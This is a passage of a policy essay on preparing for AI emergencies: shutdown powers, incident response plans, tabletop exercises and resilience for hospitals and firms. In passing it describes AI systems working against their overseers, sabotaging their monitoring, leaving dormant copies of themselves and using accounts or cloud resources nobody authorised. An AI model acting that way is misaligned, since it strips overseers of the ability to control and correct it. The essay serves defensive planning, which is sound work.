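An order to a developer also cannot stop copies that the developer does not control, such as copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that other people have downloaded. The bill would not cover a criminal group running a copy for its own use, because the group does not sell access and earns far less than $500 million from the technology.

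The hardest case is a government that does not want to shut a system down. The AI Kill Switch Act allows the Secretary to order a shutdown but does not require it, and no citizen or court could use the Act to demand one. If a dangerous system belonged to the Pentagon, the Secretary would have to act against another member of the cabinet, and the president could dismiss whichever of them he disagreed with. Congress would receive a report after each order but no explanation if the Secretary learned of an incident and did nothing. Requiring the Secretary to explain inaction would be a small addition to the bill and would create a record of who knew about the danger and decided to let the system run.

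## Planning and rehearsing for failure

A shutdown order cannot stop uncontrolled copies of an AI system, or a government that wants to keep its own system running. Hospitals, companies and ministries therefore also need plans for harm that continues after a shutdown order.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, found in July 2025 that governments still had no common way to analyse or respond to a loss of control. It also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. That September, a British think tank concluded that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). In February 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the government's register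 of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but listing a risk doesn't give anybody the authority to act on it.

### The parts of a plan

A plan starts with a short list of named scenarios, because a hospital that has lost its booking software needs different help from one whose patient records are wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough way to sort them into three levels of increasing severity: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. A deviation causes less economic damage than American agencies require for a national-level event, while strict loss of control includes outcomes such as human extinction. A company could handle a deviation itself and call in the government for anything worse, though in a strict case nobody would be left to carry out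 the plan.

These degrees depend on the final damage, which nobody knows in the first hour, so the plan also needs warning signs that staff can see early. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best signs of a coming loss of control, and models may behave differently in tests. Ordinary operational signs are easier to agree on, such as an agent using an account that nobody gave it, or a gap in its activity records. The plan needs an action for each sign. For example, an engineer might have an hour to investigate one unexplained account, but would suspend the agent after a second.

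A plan should also cover who is told and how fast. Microsoft wants governments to separate three kinds of communication: compulsory reports of serious incidents, direct contact between the people containing one, and protected sharing of near misses. This makes sense, because an engineer in an emergency should not have to write a legal report before asking for help. Microsoft would give firms that deploy AI 72 hours to report an incident (Zorz, 2026, *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks*). That is much shorter than the 15 days California allows developers, but the Storm-0940 hackers sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. Anyone who can help contain an attack therefore needs a phone call within minutes, and their numbers should be on paper in case the attack takes down the staff directory.

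Somebody then has to decide what to do. An incident can involve a developer, a cloud provider and the firm using the system, and Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* still lists who should act as an open question. One organisation can settle this for itself with a plan that names a person and a deputy for each decision and states what each may do without asking permission. The rules need to be as specific as "The night engineer may disconnect any one hospital", because staff cannot use one as vague as "Senior staff will take appropriate action".

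Staff can carry out a decision quickly only if they have prepared the means beforehand. Microsoft proposes that every AI agent should have its own identity, a responsible owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. High-risk systems would also have a "safety brake", a control outside the model that can pause, isolate or end unauthorised activity. If agents have no identity or owner, staff may spend the first hours of an emergency working out which agent to stop.

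The right way to stop an AI system depends on what is going wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, for example when many trading agents interact too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against its overseers. For accidents it recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. For an adversarial AI it recommends escalating measures that people authorise one at a time, up to shutting down networks or power. This division is sensible, but staff may not know at first which kind of incident they face. In that case, they can let the circuit-breaker trip and investigate afterwards.

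Public communication is easier to prepare than most of the plan because much of it can be written before an emergency. A hospital could draft a notice telling patients which clinics are open, what to bring if staff cannot see their records, and when to expect the next update. The company's lawyers could approve the notice in advance, with blanks for the time and place.

Recovery begins only after responders have removed the cause. Gruetzemacher calls this step "threat neutralization" and warns that relaxing containment before completing it restores the earlier conditions. For instance, an AI might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. Recovery can also take far longer than the emergency. Criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware in May 2021 and gave it a decryption key within a week, but the service needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems.

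Finally, somebody has to review what happened, which is harder with AI. After an ordinary software fault, engineers can repeat the input that caused it and confirm that their repair works. Microsoft points out that an AI model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day. Suppose a model sabotages its monitoring in one trial out of fifty, and engineers think they have fixed it. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no sabotage in twenty further trials. Getting that chance below 5% would take 149 trials.

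Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing safeguards at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. For example, a company that wrote its plan in January would need to reassess it if it gave its agent access to the payment system in March.

### When a person is behind the harm

Most published plans deal with an AI that escapes control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) covers both loss of control and malicious people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. Much of the response is the same in either case, since a hospital has to treat patients no matter who or what crashed its computers. But several parts of the response need to change when a person is responsible.

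A human attacker who is blocked from using one tool can switch to another. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where he could sell it. No single supplier could have seen the whole crime or stopped it. After the first successful block, responders should therefore expect the attacker to try another route. The attacker may also read their press releases, so they should not announce which weakness they are repairing until they have finished.

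Responders also need to preserve evidence. Wiping the machines and starting again may be the quickest way to fix a faulty system, but after an attack it could destroy the records that would identify the attacker. Responders should first copy the logs, memory and the agent's instructions, and record who handled the copies so that a court will accept them. The plan should specify how long they may spend on this while patients are waiting. They could compromise by copying a few affected machines fully and restarting the rest.

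Police and intelligence services should be on the contact list from the start. The police can obtain records from a hosting company or ask an exchange to freeze a ransom payment, and intelligence agencies may know whether a foreign state is involved. But their aims can conflict with the victim's. Investigators may want to watch an attacker for another day to identify him, while a hospital wants him out of its systems immediately. It helps to agree beforehand that the hospital decides whenever lives are at risk.

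Plans need to change most when the person is an insider. Nearly every company's plan tells staff to inform the chief executive, which is useless if she ordered the safeguards turned off. The plan needs a second route to someone she cannot dismiss, such as a board member or a regulator, and the people who receive the alarm should not all report to the same manager. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments give AI developers' employees disclosure channels and whistleblower protection. Employees are much more likely to use such a channel if they have its phone number in advance.

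### An attack that no developer can stop

Suppose a group runs twelve hospitals, and a criminal gang attacks them with an altered open-weight model running on rented servers. The times below are invented.

| Time | What happens | What well-prepared staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | One hospital's laboratory system stops, and a monitor flags logins from unfamiliar accounts | The night engineer cuts the hospital's outside connections on her own authority |
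| 02:30 | Wards cannot open patient records | Nurses switch to paper drug charts and to patient summaries printed at midnight |
| 03:15 | Two more hospitals report the same fault | The duty director calls the national cybersecurity agency and the police, and engineers start copying evidence |
| 04:00 | Investigators conclude that the attackers are using an altered open-weight model | The model's developer says it cannot stop it but shares what it knows, and the police ask a hosting company to cut off the attackers' servers |
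| 05:00 | The attack resumes from another country and reaches a fourth hospital | The director cuts the other eight hospitals' links to the internet and to each other |
| 07:00 | Ambulances queue outside the four affected hospitals | Controllers divert them, and the group publishes a list of open clinics |
| 11:00 | The gang demands a ransom | The police advise on all contact with it |
| 16:00 | Engineers repair the weakness at the first hospital | They restore one system from an offline backup and watch it for two hours before reconnecting anything else |

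Calling the developer at four o'clock is worthwhile because its engineers may recognise how the model behaves, but waiting for them to act would be a mistake. The hospitals can still control their own networks and the police can pursue the gang's servers and money, although none of these steps switches off the model.

At five o'clock, with eight of the twelve hospitals still working, the director faces the most difficult decision, which is whether to shut down the computers in all twelve. Suppose each hospital normally treats 100 emergency patients a day and can treat 60 using paper records. With four hospitals affected, 160 patients a day must go elsewhere, and the other eight have just enough room because each can take 20 more. If the director shuts down the computers in all twelve, the group has no room for 480 patients a day.

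If a precautionary shutdown lasts one day and an attacked hospital works on paper for fourteen, shutting down prevents more disruption than it causes when a hospital's chance of being hit exceeds one in fourteen, or about 7%. The director should shut down everything at five o'clock by that measure, but it doesn't account for whether other hospitals have room for displaced patients, who may die if there is none. In the table, she therefore cuts only the outside links and leaves each hospital's internal network running. She can do that only if engineers have checked beforehand which systems keep working without the internet.

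### A model withdrawn overnight

A company can also lose an AI service without being attacked, as Anthropic's customers did after the US government's order in June 2026. *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* discusses a scenario in which Europe depends on frontier models and the computers that run them, and others can cut off its access to both. McEachran (2026) urges organisations to plan for a shutdown in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

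Suppose a British freight company uses an American AI model to plan routes for two thousand lorries. At ten o'clock one evening, the model stops responding. The night manager cannot tell whether this is a temporary fault or a permanent withdrawal, so the company's rule is to treat any failure longer than half an hour as a withdrawal.

At half past ten she suspends the route-planning agent's accounts, because if the service briefly returned, the agent might resume half-finished work and book the same lorry twice. Her engineers then start a substitute. Another model from the same developer would be a poor choice, since the June order covered two of Anthropic's models, and a second American supplier might fall under the same order. An open-weight model on the company's own computers is safer in this respect, because nobody can withdraw it. But it may be less capable, and the company needs to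 have tested it on real routes beforehand.

By midnight the substitute is producing routes, but one in ten is impossible, so people must check them all. The company saves a copy of its routes every evening, so 1,400 lorries can repeat a regular journey, which leaves 600 to plan. Ten planners, who can each check or write twelve routes an hour, start with the lorries that carry medicine and food and finish at five in the morning. Without the saved copy, they would have to plan all 2,000, which would take almost seventeen hours.

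At nine o'clock the company's lawyers find out why the model disappeared. If the cause is a trade dispute between two governments, the company can concentrate on keeping its lorries moving. If officials think the model is dangerous, the company also has to search for anything its own agent did without permission, such as opening cloud accounts.

Manual work is expensive, and the ten planners can't do this every night for a month. The company would need to bring in more staff, reduce its service or improve the substitute. The first night would also be much harder if the company had dismissed its planners two years earlier because the software did their job. Planning by hand for one night every three months would keep the planners in practice and show how many people the company needs.

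### What happened in the exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through the decisions they would make in an invented emergency. The US government and AI companies held their first joint tabletop exercise, which lasted four hours, in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Officials did not disclose the scenario.

RAND has since published more about its own exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) deals with biological threats. The exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) most resemble the attack on the hospitals.

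| Exercises | Who took part | What they faced |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues: four, in 2025 | 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest analysts | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls |
| Shenk and colleagues: ten | 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons |
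| Shamir and colleagues: three, in Germany, the Netherlands and France | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the government, for cyberattacks; then an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards appears |

In the American cyberattack exercises, participants played the president's national security advisers and had to recommend a response. They disagreed most about who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI was acting alone. They could hardly do both, and in the first part of the exercise they couldn't find out which was true. Some looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

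Participants also wanted to shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and infrastructure, but did not know which systems were at greatest risk or whether the government could switch them off selectively. They used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which is much too broad to identify specific equipment to disconnect, such as a particular water pump. In two exercises, they discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

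The European officials, playing cabinet ministers, spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no baseline assessment of which essential systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also depended on FlowGPT's developer to tell them how dangerous its model was. The government had funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, which gives a minister a motive to leave a harmful system running.

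When the open-weight model appeared, the officials lost even the influence they had over FlowGPT's developer. Their discussion turned to protecting infrastructure and working with allies, but international negotiations moved too slowly to help. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments should agree on crisis procedures in calmer times, when they can put off the most divisive questions. The officials also found that specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence.

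In the biological exercises, participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI had added to an old threat or changed it completely, and whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which would help in any of these cases.

Exercises like these are good at revealing missing information, such as the list of systems to switch off, but they are weaker evidence of how leaders would behave. The American cyberattack exercises lasted only two hours, most participants were analysts, and nobody faced real consequences. The tools that participants requested are also untested. A faster way to identify an attacker, for example, might not have changed their decisions. Smith and colleagues plan to test this by giving later groups some of the tools that earlier groups requested.

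Curi reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also privately rehearsed the political reaction to a catastrophe, and that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Rehearsing how to influence legislation may be useful to a company, but it does little to help hospitals keep running without power.

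Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticizes American cybersecurity policy for following the same script for thirty years, in which experts treat catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic. If an exercise always ends in disaster, participants learn nothing about which early decisions would have prevented it. Officials who expect panic may also withhold information that people need.

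### The case for resilience

Some researchers think governments should put much more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. AI may keep improving quickly, but people and organisations usually take longer to change how they work, and this may slow its effects on society. If so, institutions have some time to prepare.

Resilience helps even when nobody can predict who will cause the harm. Rules for developers do not bind a gang with an open-weight model, but installing software updates makes a hospital harder to attack with any model. Paper drug charts work equally well after a cyberattack, a withdrawn service or a burst pipe in the server room. The spending is easier to justify because the hospital benefits even if no AI disaster happens.

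Patching, which means installing repairs for known software flaws, is probably the best place to start. Most of the attacks in autumn 2026 used weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. Microsoft wants governments to speed up repairs, strengthen widely used open-source software and give more defenders access to AI tools. Hospitals can't install every update at once, because a faulty one could stop a scanner. They can test each update on a few machines first, but they need enough spare equipment to do so.

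Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the customer and the genetic sequence. Their software compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and staff examine any match before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening does not depend on knowing which AI model, if any, advised the customer, but nearly all suppliers must do it, because an attacker needs only one that does not. Screening is a form of prevention, but like patching, it protects people after a dangerous capability has spread.

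Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development or solving alignment. He also argues that it makes a shutdown more likely when one is needed, because an official who knows that hospitals have backup power and cities have food reserves will be less afraid to disconnect a network. This is plausible, since weaker evidence is enough to justify a shutdown that would do less harm.

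Recovery plans are worthless against harm that leaves nothing to recover, such as an engineered disease that kills almost everyone or a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Suppose prevention would halve the chance of a disaster and recovery plans would halve the damage. The two would be about equally valuable against an attack on a bank, but only prevention would help against human extinction, since no one would be left to recover.

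Gruetzemacher partly accepts this. He says that a scenario in which people could never regain control needs no response plan, because no response would work. But resilience built beforehand might make the disaster severe but recoverable. For example, engineers could fit power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override, and disease surveillance might catch an outbreak while it is still small. Both measures have to work before the disaster becomes irreversible, and neither is certain to.

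The right balance between prevention and resilience depends on the decision. A hospital group cannot influence what an AI company trains, so it should spend its money on software updates, backups and paper charts. A chief executive may have to decide whether to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. She cannot rely on everyone else's resilience, because vaccines would take months and she could never take the weights back.

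### How to judge a plan

Whether anyone has tested a shutdown plan, and on which system, is more revealing than the plan's length. A long document may impress an auditor without helping anyone in an emergency. A test on a spare copy of a system may miss other software that depends on the real one, so switching off the real system for ten minutes on a quiet night would be a better test. Somebody should then search for copies that are still running, since OpenAI overlooked one for six days in July.

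Every decision also needs a deputy who can make it. Suppose a response requires five decisions by five people, each with an 80% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes. If their availability is independent, there is only a 33% chance that all five answer in time. With one equally available deputy for each person, the chance of reaching someone for every decision rises to 82%, and with two deputies each, to 96%. These chances would be much lower if everyone were at the same event, such as a staff party, so a plan should not rely on people who are usually away together.

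The response time in the last drill is hard to judge without knowing how quickly the harm could happen. A 90-minute response could have limited the attack on Hugging Face, which unfolded over hours, but not the theft from Binance, which took minutes. For harm that fast, a company needs automatic limits that take effect before anyone can respond.

A drill is a better test if it comes without warning, at night, with the person in charge told to stay out of it. Staff who know the date will keep their phones charged and their contact lists up to date. The organisers could also tell one team that the chief executive ordered the system kept running, and see whom its members call.
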